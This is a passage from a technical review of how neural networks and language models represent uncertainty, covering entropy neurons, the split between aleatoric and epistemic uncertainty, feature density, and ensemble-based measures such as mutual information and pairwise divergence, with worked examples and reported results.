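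They then tested whether the neurons affect which source of information a model relies on. Each prompt contained a false statement followed by the same sentence with the last word missing: "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". A model can answer "Italy" from the context, "France" from its training, or something else. In Phi-1.5 they ablated 12 entropy neurons, fewer than 0.2% of the neurons in the last layer. Of the prompts where the model had given neither answer, 2.5% switched to the answer in the context, compared with 0.3% when they ablated 12 random neurons. Of the prompts it had answered from training, 0.4% switched, compared with 0.2% for the random neurons.

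Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons play a significant role in suppressing copying. The direction of the effect fits the findings on repeated text, but the effect is small. In Phi-1.5, at least 96% of the answers in each group stayed in the same category. Across all switches between categories, the entropy neurons had more influence than about 99% of random sets of neurons in Phi-1.5, Llama-3-8B and GPT-2, but only 91% in Mistral-7B.

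The switches also show that an entropy neuron can change the top token, although assuming that it doesn't is a good approximation. The models always produced the most probable token, and rescaling the logits alone never changes which token that is. The neurons must therefore have had small direct effects on particular logits, or have changed the balance between the scaled logits and constant biases, which do not shrink with them.

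After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further to follow instructions, which often changes its confidence. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) tests whether entropy neurons are responsible. It compares the ten strongest candidates in the base model with those in its further-trained versions, finds that they are largely the same neurons with similar output weights, and concludes that entropy neurons cannot explain the difference in confidence. The evidence doesn't establish this, because the same neuron with the same output weights will raise entropy more if earlier layers activate it more strongly. One would also have to compare the neurons' activations on the same text.

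Even less is known about reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that this training can make the output entropy very low, and attributes the drop mainly to the tokens of answers that earned more reward than expected. Entropy neurons could still play a large part in the drop or none, because this explanation covers only the rewards.

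### Do the neurons respond to missing knowledge?

The experiments establish that certain neurons control confidence. Their activity would indicate missing knowledge only if it were higher on a question like "kichwa" than on the toss of a fair coin. None of the ablations tests this, and the hedging pattern doesn't imply it. Shrinking the logits lowers the average loss wherever a model is overconfident, whether it has overlooked noise in the data or never learned the answer, so training would favour such a neuron in both cases.

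Repeated text is evidence against a simple link between neuron 2378's activation and the model's ignorance. The neuron is highly active exactly where the answer appears earlier in the text and the model can copy it. This activation could protect against copying errors, but treating it as a sign of ignorance would still produce many false alarms.

*INTRYGUE* (Kuleshova, Volodichev et al., 2026) found the same conflict when a model answers questions using retrieved documents. On correctly answered questions, ablating the five strongest induction heads raised both loss and entropy, so on balance these heads support the right answer and make the model more confident. But the ablation also made the entropy neurons less active, and ablating those neurons directly lowered the entropy. So when a model correctly copies from a document, its entropy neurons raise the entropy and make a well-supported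 answer look less certain.

To correct for this, Kuleshova and colleagues multiply the entropy by a measure of how inactive the induction heads are, so that entropy counts for less when the model is copying. On long answers to web search questions, scored by the highest token entropy in each answer, the correction raised the AUROC for detecting unsupported answers from 65% to 72% for Llama-2-7B and from 62% to 73% for Llama-2-13B (both 2023). On short conversational answers, where the average token entropy already worked well, it raised the AUROC only from 79% to 80% for Qwen3-8B and from 75% to 76% for gemma-3-4b (both 2025), which is well within the variation between runs.

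The gains on long answers show that induction-head activity carries information that entropy lacks, but the correction uses only the heads, so the gains don't establish that the entropy neurons caused entropy's errors. A more direct test would ablate the entropy neurons and measure whether entropy then separates right from wrong answers better.

Other researchers start from the errors and look for neurons that predict them. *H-Neurons* (2025) reports that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons are enough to predict whether it will give a made-up answer. These neurons need not overlap with entropy neurons, because a neuron can predict errors without changing the entropy, and an entropy neuron can be active on correct answers. It is also unclear how general they are. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) points out that *H-Neurons* tests whether a classifier trained on one dataset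 works on another, but not whether the same neurons are found in both.

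## What one output distribution can and cannot say about missing knowledge

Finding the neurons that raise a network's entropy does not explain why the entropy is high on a particular input. What a high value can mean depends on what training rewards, and splitting the loss into one term per input makes this visible. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that a training example has the input $x$, $p(y \mid x)$ the true label probabilities for that input, and $q(y \mid x)$ the network's output. The expected cross-entropy loss is

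$$\sum_x p(x)\,\Big[H\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\big) + D\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the labels, which the network cannot change. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra loss from outputting $q$ instead of the true probabilities. It is zero only when the two agree, so wherever there are training data, minimizing the loss makes the output entropy equal the entropy of the labels. For an input that never occurs, $p(x)$ is zero, so its term vanishes and every output gives the same loss.

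This is why the fair coin and "kichwa" can have the same entropy, and also why they may not. If the shared weights happen to produce (0.999, 0.001) for "kichwa", the entropy is 0.008 nats, which wrongly suggests that the network has learned the answer.

Entropy can rank two predictions in the wrong order of epistemic uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman quote the example of a weather forecaster who may be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or may estimate it at 20% from very little data. The 50% forecast has an entropy of 0.69 nats, while the 20% forecast has an entropy of only 0.50 nats despite being less well supported.

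Checking calibration does not help, because a network can be perfectly calibrated without having learned anything. The problem can also arise when some of the training data is relevant. In a noisy version of the hidden-bit case in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, one in ten relevant labels contradicts the bit. If only one training example in a thousand is relevant, the paper's bound implies that at least a quarter of the initial epistemic uncertainty remains after 780 examples.

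*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) trained five networks on the same one-dimensional toy problem. All five had high entropy where the classes overlapped. In a region without training data, the entropy was high or low depending on the network.

They also prove that some of this inconsistency is unavoidable if disagreement between networks indicates missing knowledge. Suppose two networks output (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99) for an unfamiliar input, while both output (0.5, 0.5) for a noisy one. The average prediction is (0.5, 0.5) for both inputs, but each network's output has an entropy of 0.06 nats on the unfamiliar input and 0.69 on the noisy one. In general, if an ensemble's average predictions for two inputs have the same entropy but its members disagree more about one of them, at least one member must have lower entropy on that input.

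### When the data contain little noise

Someone who uses a network often has information that its output doesn't contain. If they know that every training image has one clear label, high entropy is unlikely to come from noise and probably comes from missing knowledge. Mukhoti and colleagues state this condition for predictive entropy, the entropy of several networks' averaged output. Predictive entropy is the sum of an aleatoric term, for noise, and an epistemic term, for missing knowledge. If the aleatoric term is at most 0.05 nats, a predictive entropy of 0.60 nats means that the epistemic term is at least 0.55 nats.

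Many standard image benchmarks meet the condition. MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) are curated and contain few ambiguous images. Mukhoti and colleagues use this to explain why earlier studies found that predictive entropy detected foreign images better than mutual information did.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* supports the same case with earlier experiments that tracked how far predictive entropy fell as the training set grew. For small training sets, assuming that all of the entropy would eventually disappear would have predicted the fall more accurately than mutual information did. Most of the initial entropy in those experiments therefore came from missing knowledge.

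On clean data, where each input has one right answer, high output entropy from a single network is good evidence of missing knowledge. Many medical images and road scenes do not meet this condition, and neither does ordinary text, where several next tokens are usually acceptable. Even on clean data, low entropy is weak evidence of knowledge, since two networks that output (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99) for the same input both have low entropy and cannot both be right. How often a network has low entropy without knowledge has to be measured. A single network trained on CIFAR-10 gave images of house numbers, which it had not been trained on, higher entropy than CIFAR-10 photographs in 94% of pairs.

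### Ambiguous digits and foreign images

To test entropy on noisy data, Mukhoti and colleagues built Dirty-MNIST, which is half ordinary MNIST and half ambiguous digits. They made the ambiguous digits with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short vector and rebuilds the image from it. Mixing the vectors of a 4 and a 9, for example, and rebuilding gives an image that might be read as either digit. An ensemble of MNIST classifiers assigned label probabilities to each image, and the researchers randomly drew several labels from them, so the same image could appear once as a 4 and once as a 9. They filtered out junk images by how strongly the classifiers disagreed, and kept images with a wide range of entropies in each class. This gave 60,000 ambiguous images for training and 10,000 for testing.

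They then trained new networks of three designs and plotted the output entropy for clear digits, ambiguous digits and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing. Clear digits had low entropy and ambiguous digits had high entropy. This separation is partly a result of the training, because the random labels forced the new networks to reproduce the spread of the old ones. The clothing images are the more informative test. Their entropies ranged from low to high, and the researchers call them indistinguishable from those of the digits, so neither a high nor a low value could show whether an image was a digit or clothing.

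They add that aleatoric uncertainty is undefined for an input that the data source never produces, because the conditional probability $p(y \mid x) = p(x, y)/p(x)$ would be zero divided by zero. So when a digit classifier receives an image of a shoe, its entropy does not measure noise either.

### Fitting a feature density

Feature density is how common an input's last-layer activations are among those of the training data. Mukhoti and colleagues fit it after training and leave the network's weights as they are. They run the training set through the network once and collect the last-layer vector $f$ for each example. For each class $c$ they compute the average vector $\mu_c$, the covariance matrix $\Sigma_c$, which describes how the activations vary together, and the share $\pi_c$ of examples that belong to the class. The density of a new input is

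$$q(f) = \sum_c \pi_c\, \mathcal{N}(f;\, \mu_c, \Sigma_c)$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is the Gaussian density. Suppose there is only one activation and two equally common classes, with averages of −2 and 2 and a variance of 1. A classifier that has learned the correct probabilities for these classes gives:

| Activation | Output | Entropy (nats) | Log density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, typical of one class | (0.9997, 0.0003) | 0.003 | −1.6 |
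| 0, halfway between the classes | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.69 | −2.9 |
| 10, far from both | (1.0, 0.0) | Almost 0 | −33.6 |

The most unusual input has the lowest entropy, but its low density clearly shows that it is unusual. Density also uses information that entropy cannot, because with three classes and 64 features, 62 directions in feature space have no effect on the entropy, while the Gaussians used to compute density cover all 64.

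The method fails if the network maps a shoe and a digit to nearly the same activations, a problem called feature collapse. To prevent this, Mukhoti and colleagues use residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and spectral normalisation, which limits how strongly a layer can stretch its input. Together these encourage distances between activations to stay roughly proportional to distances between inputs. The densities of digits and clothing did not overlap in a ResNet-18 with both features, but they did in LeNet and VGG-16, two older designs with neither.

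Clear and ambiguous digits had overlapping densities, so density cannot replace entropy. The researchers therefore check density first, distrusting the output when it is low and treating the entropy as a measure of ambiguity when it is high. The Gaussians could also supply class probabilities, but the fit that best describes the activations is generally not the one that best predicts the labels, so they compute the entropy from the softmax output.

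The pattern also appears when a network labels every pixel in ordinary photographs. Entropy was high along the edges of objects, where the correct label is ambiguous. In one example, the network mislabelled a large patch. Density was low across the whole patch, but entropy was high only along the edges. This example illustrates the pattern rather than measuring it.

In another test, Mukhoti and colleagues trained the ResNet-18 on 1%, 2% and 10% of Dirty-MNIST, or about 1,200, 2,400 and 12,000 images. The feature density of the test images rose with the size of the training set, while their output entropy stayed about the same. They conclude that density behaves like a measure of epistemic uncertainty and entropy like a measure of aleatoric uncertainty.

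The entropy result is the more convincing of the two. A network trained on 1,200 images presumably has more epistemic uncertainty than one trained on 12,000, yet its entropy was no higher. The rise in density may have another cause, because 1% of the data provides only about 120 images per class, too few to estimate how the 512 activations in the last layer of a ResNet-18 vary together. The log densities in this test span hundreds of trillions, compared with a few thousand for the network trained on all the data. Part of the rise probably comes from a numerically better fit of the Gaussians rather than from anything the network learned.

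### Choosing which images to label

Active learning is a practical test of these measures. A network starts with a few labelled examples and repeatedly selects more from a large unlabelled pool for a person to label. A good selection rule favours examples the network can learn from and avoids those whose labels are mostly noise. Mukhoti and colleagues started with 20 labelled digits. In each round they added the five highest-scoring images and retrained the network, stopping at 300 labels.

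On clean MNIST, a single network needed 245 labels to reach 90% accuracy when images were selected by output entropy, and 160 when they were selected by feature density. An ensemble of three networks needed 185 labels with predictive entropy and 155 with mutual information. The pool contained hardly any noise, so noise can't explain why output entropy did so much worse. A more likely reason is that a single network is sometimes confident about images it has not learned to classify, and selecting by entropy passes over them. The ensemble's predictive entropy does better because its members' predictions can differ on such images, although an ensemble also tends to be more accurate than a single network.

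The researchers then filled the pool with 60,000 ambiguous images and 1,000 clear ones. Accuracy peaked at 50% when they chose images to label by output entropy, but reached 70% with 240 labels when they used feature density instead. Ambiguous digits have the highest entropy, so choosing by entropy mostly selects images whose labels are partly random. Feature density also did better than the ensemble's predictive entropy, and the gap widened as the training set grew.

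Feature density worked much worse with a VGG-16 than with the regularised ResNet-18, so its advantage depends on how well the features separate unlike images. A pool with 60 ambiguous images per clear one is an extreme case, built to expose the problem. The disadvantage of using entropy on a real pool depends on how much of the pool is ambiguous, but the clean test shows some disadvantage even with almost no noise.

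### The dispute over the two categories

These experiments take for granted that uncertainty divides into an aleatoric and an epistemic part, which several recent papers dispute. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* argues that two terms are too few. Researchers use them for a model's uncertainty, for how that uncertainty would change with more data, for the model's accuracy and for the spread of the data, and these can all differ. In place of the two categories it defines the reducible part of uncertainty directly. When entropy is the measure, this is

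$$\text{reducible} = H(\text{now}) - \mathbb{E}\big[H(\text{after unlimited further data})\big]$$

For the coin of unknown bias, the entropy of the next toss is 0.69 nats. Unlimited tosses would reveal the bias, and the entropy would then average 0.50 nats over all possible biases, so 0.19 nats are reducible. A coin that the observer knows to be fair also has an entropy of 0.69 nats, but none of it is reducible. Since nobody has unlimited data, the paper recommends estimating the reduction from a realistic amount. For the coin of unknown bias, one more toss would lower the entropy by 0.06 nats on average.

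Reducible uncertainty, the amount by which enough data would lower the network's entropy, depends on the loss function, the learning method and how the data are collected, and it can be negative. If a network outputs (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the true probabilities are (0.3, 0.2, 0.5), enough data would raise its entropy from 0.80 to 1.03 nats. Its reducible uncertainty is therefore −0.23 nats, even though it lacked knowledge. The definition starts from the network's current beliefs, however wrong they are, so the paper warns that uncertainty alone does not reliably show whether to trust a model.

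*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* keeps the aleatoric category but splits the epistemic one by whether more data of the same kind would help or only data of a different kind. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues classify uncertainty as epistemic if an available experiment can reduce it. The same uncertainty can then be epistemic for someone with a dictionary and effectively aleatoric for someone without one. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) had already observed that reducibility depends heavily on how one defines knowledge.

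*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) retains both categories but notes that a richer model can explain variation that a simpler one treats as noise. High entropy can thus reflect missing knowledge even where training data are plentiful, as with the two classes that overlap on one feature but can be separated using two. *Why machine learning models fail to fully capture epistemic uncertainty* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) makes a related criticism of methods that try to separate the two kinds of uncertainty by predicting a distribution over probabilities. It argues that these methods miss model bias, the systematic error of a model that does not capture the true pattern.

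Others would give up the two-way division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* finds that popular definitions contradict each other and proposes a spectrum of uncertainties. *Position* argues that two numbers are too limited for language-model agents, which interact with users. The division still has supporters. The thesis *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) treats it as a key distinction but acknowledges doubts about whether the two kinds can be cleanly separated in large models. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) cites a paper whose title calls the dichotomy "Meaningful and Indispensable".

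Much of this dispute is about which quantities the names should refer to, and it gives little support for using output entropy as an epistemic measure. The refined definitions that quantify reducible uncertainty all compare the current entropy with the entropy expected after some change, such as more training data, a different kind of observation or a clarified question. One output distribution provides only the current entropy. The expected entropy has to come from elsewhere, and the usual substitute for collecting new data is to train several networks and compare their answers.

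## Disagreement between models and the entropy decomposition

Networks trained separately on the same data tend to agree where the data determine the answer, and may disagree where the data do not. Comparing them can substitute for collecting new data, because new data would rule out some of the networks that fit the existing data equally well.

### The posterior and ensembles

The Bayesian form of this idea starts from a prior $p(w)$, a distribution over a network's possible weights $w$ before training. Bayes' theorem combines it with the training data $\mathcal{D}$ to give the posterior, the distribution over weights that remain plausible:

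$$p(w \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\,p(w)$$

The factor $p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)$ is the probability that a network with weights $w$ gives to all the training labels together. Minus its logarithm is the total cross-entropy loss, so a network with a lower loss is more plausible unless the prior makes its weights improbable. A common prior is a Gaussian centred on zero, which amounts to a penalty on large weights. Ordinary training with such a penalty looks for one peak of the posterior and ignores all the other plausible weights. A Bayesian prediction averages over them:

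$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\,dw$$

The same kind of average gave ½ for the coin of unknown bias. Nobody can compute the integral for a network with millions of weights, so researchers average over a sample of networks instead, usually an ensemble of five or ten trained from different random starting weights. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, justifies treating them as approximate draws from the posterior on the grounds that the random starts and the noise in training lead to different solutions, and the penalty on large weights acts as a prior. The approximation is rough, and the compute needed for training grows in proportion to the number of networks. Two methods that need less compute build the sample around a single trained network. The Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian to the posterior near that network's weights, and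 Monte Carlo dropout runs the network repeatedly with random parts switched off.

Mukhoti and colleagues point out that a small ensemble gives an unbiased estimate of the average prediction but a biased estimate of the disagreement between models. The estimate of disagreement is too low on average, because a few networks give only some of the answers that further training runs would produce.

### Splitting the predictive entropy

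Let the $M$ members of an ensemble output the distributions $p_1, \dots, p_M$ for one input, and let $\bar p$ be their average. Inserting the definition of the average into the predictive entropy gives

$$H(\bar p) = -\sum_y \bar p(y)\log \bar p(y) = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sum_y p_m(y)\log \bar p(y)$$

Each inner sum is the cross-entropy loss that $\bar p$ would incur on average if member $m$ were right. That loss is the member's own entropy plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra loss from using $\bar p$ instead of $p_m$. So

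$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m D(p_m \,\|\, \bar p)$$

The first term on the right is the average output entropy, and the second is the mutual information between the label and the choice of member. It measures how much one would learn about the label, on average, by finding out which member is right. The standard reading takes the average output entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and the mutual information as epistemic uncertainty. Two ensembles with the same average prediction, (0.5, 0.5), show the difference:

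| Members | Predictive entropy | Average output entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

Taking exponentials turns the sum into a product of effective sizes. In the ensemble that disagrees, the average prediction has an effective size of 2, which is 1.38 answers per member times 1.44 effectively distinct members. For the coin of unknown bias, the mutual information is 0.19 nats, which is the uncertainty that unlimited tosses would remove.

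Every term is a smooth function of the members' probabilities and so of their logits. For the mutual information $I$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial I}{\partial z_{m,i}} = \frac{p_{m,i}}{M}\left(\log\frac{p_{m,i}}{\bar p_i} - D(p_m \,\|\, \bar p)\right)$$

where $z_{m,i}$ is member $m$'s logit for class $i$. For the member that outputs (0.9, 0.1), the gradient with respect to the larger logit is 0.10. At first the whole increase comes from that member's falling entropy, since the predictive entropy is already at its maximum. If the members agree exactly, the gradient is zero for all of them, so gradient ascent can't start a disagreement.

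In the one-dimensional toy problem where five networks had inconsistent entropies away from the training data, Mukhoti and colleagues also treated the five networks as an ensemble. The ensemble's predictive entropy was high both in the gap without training data and where the classes overlapped, but its mutual information was high only in the gap.

Mutual information can be zero even when the ensemble members don't know the true probabilities. If several networks that don't know Swahili all output (0.5, 0.5) for "kichwa", the decomposition attributes all 0.69 nats of entropy to noise. In an informal note, Kirsch, signing as Andreas (2021), considered ensembles whose members become better at giving near-uniform outputs for unfamiliar inputs, for instance because they trained on such inputs. The members then stop disagreeing on these inputs, and the output entropy of each member becomes a good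 sign that an input is unfamiliar.

### Why more disagreement can mean lower output entropy

The decomposition also yields the proof that an ensemble's members can rank two inputs in the opposite order to its mutual information. Suppose the mutual information of input 1 exceeds that of input 2 by more than $\delta$, and their predictive entropies differ by at most $\varepsilon$. Write $P$ for predictive entropy, $I$ for mutual information and $A$ for average output entropy, so that $A = P - I$. Then

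$$A_1 - A_2 = (P_1 - P_2) - (I_1 - I_2) < \varepsilon - \delta$$

An average can be that much lower only if at least one of the numbers in it is. So for some member $m$,

$$H_m(x_1) < H_m(x_2) - (\delta - \varepsilon)$$

If two inputs differ in mutual information by more than $\delta = 0.30$ nats and in predictive entropy by at most $\varepsilon = 0.10$ nats, then at least one member's output entropy is more than $\delta - \varepsilon = 0.20$ nats lower on the input about which the members disagree more. If $\varepsilon$ is larger than $\delta$, the bound still holds but is negative, so every member may have higher entropy on that input.

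The proposition is false without the condition on predictive entropy, which Mukhoti and colleagues omit from their verbal summary. Suppose two members output (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) for one input, and both output (0.99, 0.01) for another. The first input has higher mutual information, 0.37 against 0, but each member's output entropy is also higher, 0.33 against 0.06. Foreign images often differ from clear photographs in the same way, so a single network's entropy can distinguish them well. The proposition applies to comparisons between an unfamiliar input and a noisy one with similar predictive entropy.

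It also guarantees only that some members reverse the order, not how many. To see how much networks differ in practice, Mukhoti and colleagues trained 30 networks on CIFAR-10 and gave them images of house numbers. The distribution of output entropies varied considerably between networks. Entropy varied most across networks for images with intermediate mutual information. At low mutual information the networks output similar distributions, and at very high mutual information all of them must be confident, so their entropies are similar again.

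### Objections to the two terms

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, accept the mathematics but question what the terms measure. They consider a learner with beliefs about which output distribution is correct, and list properties that any measures of total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty should have:

- No measure is ever negative.
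- Epistemic uncertainty is zero when the learner is certain which distribution is correct.
- Epistemic and total uncertainty are largest when all distributions are equally plausible.
- Spreading the beliefs out around the same average raises epistemic and total uncertainty.
- Shifting the beliefs towards the uniform distribution, without changing their shape, raises aleatoric and total uncertainty.
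- Shifting the beliefs without changing their shape leaves epistemic uncertainty the same.

Mutual information fails the third requirement. If a learner has seen no tosses of a coin and considers every bias equally plausible, mutual information is only 0.19 nats, while the average output entropy is 0.50. Mutual information reaches its maximum, 0.69, when the learner is sure that the coin always lands on the same side but doesn't know which side. Wimmer and colleagues argue that this second learner knows more, because only two possibilities remain, and conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance.

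Mutual information can therefore mislead as a measure of how little a learner knows, but it is the relevant quantity for choosing which examples to label. The learner with two hypotheses would learn everything from a single toss, whereas the learner with equally plausible biases expects noise to remain even after learning the bias. Kirsch defends mutual information on this ground, as the amount by which further data could reduce the uncertainty.

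Predictive entropy partly fails the requirement about spreading. It depends only on the average prediction, so it is 0.69 nats for both learners and for someone who knows the coin is fair. Wimmer and colleagues mistakenly claim that mutual information also violates this requirement. Entropy is concave, so spreading the beliefs around a fixed average cannot raise the average output entropy, and mutual information therefore cannot fall.

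The last requirement, about shifts, is less convincing. If two members assign heads probabilities of 45% and 55%, the mutual information is 0.005 nats. For members at 0% and 10%, it is 0.036 nats, although the gap is the same. Wimmer and colleagues object that epistemic uncertainty should depend only on the spread, or be higher near 50%. But mutual information is based on logarithmic loss, and confusing "impossible" with "one in ten" increases that loss more than confusing 45% with 55%.

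Wimmer and colleagues' criticism of average output entropy matters more for what we can learn from a single network's entropy. The true noise of the coin could be anything from 0 to 0.69 nats, and the average of 0.50 is neither an upper nor a lower bound on it. The noise estimate therefore depends on what the learner does not know. For the same reason, they doubt that the two kinds of uncertainty should add up to a total. If epistemic and total uncertainty share a scale and both start at its maximum, subtracting one from the other initially gives a noise estimate of zero, however noisy the data are.

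They tested the measures with ensembles of ten networks and with the Laplace approximation, on training sets from 1% to 100% of MNIST and CIFAR-10. In three of the four cases, most visibly on CIFAR-10, average output entropy started too high and fell as the training set grew. This should not happen if it measures only noise, so in these tests it also reflected some missing knowledge. But the evidence conflicts, because Mukhoti and colleagues report that the output entropy of single networks stayed roughly the same as the training set grew, on both CIFAR-10 and Dirty-MNIST.

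When Wimmer and colleagues reduced the resolution of the images, the average output entropy rose, but the mutual information mostly stayed low, even where accuracy fell sharply. They had expected the mutual information to rise somewhat. A low value isn't clearly wrong here, because the networks can all give similar, high-entropy outputs for an image of three by three pixels that doesn't contain enough information to identify its class.

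The method of sampling the posterior also affected how total entropy split into conditional entropy and mutual information. Networks trained to distinguish tall rectangles from wide ones were tested on random polygons with three to five corners. In the ensemble, both terms rose. With the Laplace approximation, almost all of the increase was in mutual information, and the total was about five times as high. Wimmer and colleagues suggest looking for better measures, or for ways to represent ignorance that are richer than a single probability distribution, such as credal sets.

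### Comparing the members in pairs

Mutual information compares each member with the average prediction, which stands in for the truth. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty*, object that the average may match no plausible model. The learner who is sure that a coin always lands the same way still has the average prediction (0.5, 0.5), which is the prediction for a fair coin, and this learner has ruled out a fair coin. They propose to let every member take the role of the truth in turn and average over all pairs:

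$$K = \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_m \sum_n D(p_m \,\|\, p_n)$$

This expected pairwise divergence equals the mutual information plus the average divergence in the opposite direction, from $\bar p$ to each member. For the members (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the pairwise divergence is 0.368 + 0.511 = 0.879 nats. Adding the average output entropy gives a new total of 1.204 nats, which is larger than the predictive entropy of 0.693 nats.

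The new total does respond to spread. It is 1 nat for the coin of unknown bias, half of it epistemic, compared with 0.69 nats for a coin known to be fair. But the measure still reflects conflict between members more than ignorance. It grows without limit as two members become certain of opposite answers, so its value when all biases are equally plausible is far below the values it can reach.

The pairwise divergence has a more useful gradient than the mutual information when ensemble members disagree confidently. If two members output (0.999, 0.001) and (0.001, 0.999), the gradient with respect to the logit of a member's preferred class is 0.25 for the pairwise divergence but 0.003 for the mutual information. An optimiser could therefore use the pairwise divergence to reduce a confident disagreement that it would barely change using the mutual information.

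Schweighofer and colleagues compared two epistemic measures, mutual information and the pairwise divergence, on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. They tested how well each measure detected images from outside those classes and difficult images, chosen because classifiers get them wrong. Across four ways of sampling the posterior, the pairwise divergence had the higher AUROC in seven of eight comparisons. The largest gain, from 69% to 81% on the difficult images, was for an ensemble whose members differed only in the last layer. For ensembles of entirely separate networks, the two measures were practically tied on images from outside the classes, and mutual information was slightly ahead on the difficult images, with 89% against 88%. The average output entropy also reached 88% on the difficult images, so separating out the disagreement gained little.

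*On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2024) places these measures in a common scheme, in which total uncertainty is the cross-entropy between the predicting model and the true model. The predicting model can be one fixed network, the ensemble average, or a random member of the ensemble. The unknown true model can be approximated in the same three ways, which gives nine combinations. Using a random member as the predicting model and the average as the true model gives predictive entropy, while using random members for both gives the pairwise total.

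In one test they kept only the predictions with the lowest uncertainty, from the best half up to all of them, and averaged the accuracy over this range. The results for ensembles of ten networks, in per cent, are averages over four image datasets:

| Score for ranking the predictions | One network predicts | The average predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 79.7 | 83.0 |
| Output entropy of one network | 87.5 | 89.2 |
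| Average output entropy | 88.0 | 90.1 |
| Predictive entropy | 88.1 | 90.2 |
| Mutual information | 88.1 | 90.1 |
| Expected pairwise divergence | 87.9 | 89.8 |
| One network's divergence from the members | 88.2 | 89.2 |
| Pairwise total | 88.2 | 90.3 |

The best score depends on which model predicts. The divergence of one network from the members did well when that network predicted and poorly when the average did. The differences are small, though, and when one network predicts, its own output entropy provides about nine tenths of the improvement over a random order. Output entropy is therefore a good indicator of errors, but errors can come from noise as well as from missing knowledge, and the test doesn't separate the two.

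No single measure did best across their other tests either. For detecting out-of-distribution images, the measures of total uncertainty and the average output entropy did much better than the epistemic measures, which Schweighofer and colleagues attribute to the low noise in the datasets. When they corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the epistemic measures did better for slight corruptions, but this advantage disappeared for severe ones. For choosing which images to label on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, scores worked better the more faithfully they captured mutual information.

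### Disagreement in larger models

Kirsch found that disagreement between models can shrink as the models grow, and began with a case where it must. Suppose half of all trained networks output (0.9, 0.1) for some input and the other half (0.1, 0.9). Now form groups of networks at random and treat each group's average as the output of one larger model:

| Networks per group | Predictive entropy | Average output entropy | Mutual information |
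|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 2 | 0.693 | 0.509 | 0.184 |
| 4 | 0.693 | 0.606 | 0.087 |

As the groups grow, their averages all approach (0.5, 0.5), so the mutual information between groups goes to zero even though nothing has been learned. The members of each group still disagree, but their disagreement now counts as entropy in the group's average output. Kirsch calls this epistemic uncertainty collapse. He demonstrated it by dividing 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups of one to twelve. With larger groups, the mutual information for images of house numbers was lower, and it was slightly worse at distinguishing those images from CIFAR-10 photographs.

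Kirsch hypothesises that wide networks average over many internal parts in a similar way. To test whether disagreement falls with width, he trained ensembles of ten networks on MNIST. The narrowest networks had hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, and the widest had 128 times as many in each layer. Accuracy stayed about the same. The gap in average mutual information between images of clothing and digits fell from 0.188 to 0.100 nats, but the AUROC for telling them apart rose from 82.4% to 84.8%. A threshold chosen for narrow networks would therefore miss more foreign images in wide ones, even if the ranking does not get worse. Kirsch cites earlier work in which similar ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 did get significantly worse at recognising foreign images as width increased.

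Internal averaging only partly explains these numbers. Averaging whole predictions leaves the predictive entropy unchanged and turns the lost disagreement into output entropy. But in Kirsch's wide networks, the gap in predictive entropy between clothing and digits also fell, from 0.482 to 0.275 nats. Subtracting the mutual information gives the gap in average output entropy, which fell from 0.294 to 0.175 nats. So on average, the wide networks were less uncertain about the clothing relative to the digits by all three measures.

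Kirsch also tried to recover the disagreement from a single wide network. He trained ten masks, each keeping only some of the network's weights, to make the resulting smaller networks accurate and the masks as different as possible. Together, the smaller networks showed nearly as much mutual information as ten separately trained networks. This is weaker evidence for hidden disagreement than it seems, because the training explicitly rewarded differences between the masks. For recognising clothing, the predictive entropy of the extracted ensemble did worse than the output entropy of the original network.

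### Disagreement between training runs and doubt inside a network

An ensemble measures how much the answer varies between training runs, not any uncertainty that a single network represents internally. If two runs produce confident but opposite answers, disagreement is high even if neither network represents any uncertainty. Disagreement can also be zero when every run produces a network that represents "kichwa" as an unknown word.

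The mutual information can also be low because the networks share a mistake, which can happen when they have the same design and training data. If the training set labels every fox as a dog, all members will assign high probability to "dog" when shown a fox, and both the mutual information and the output entropy will be close to zero. Varying the random starting weights cannot reveal this error, because no member was trained on a correct label for a fox.

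## Prediction sets and credal sets: measuring uncertainty by size

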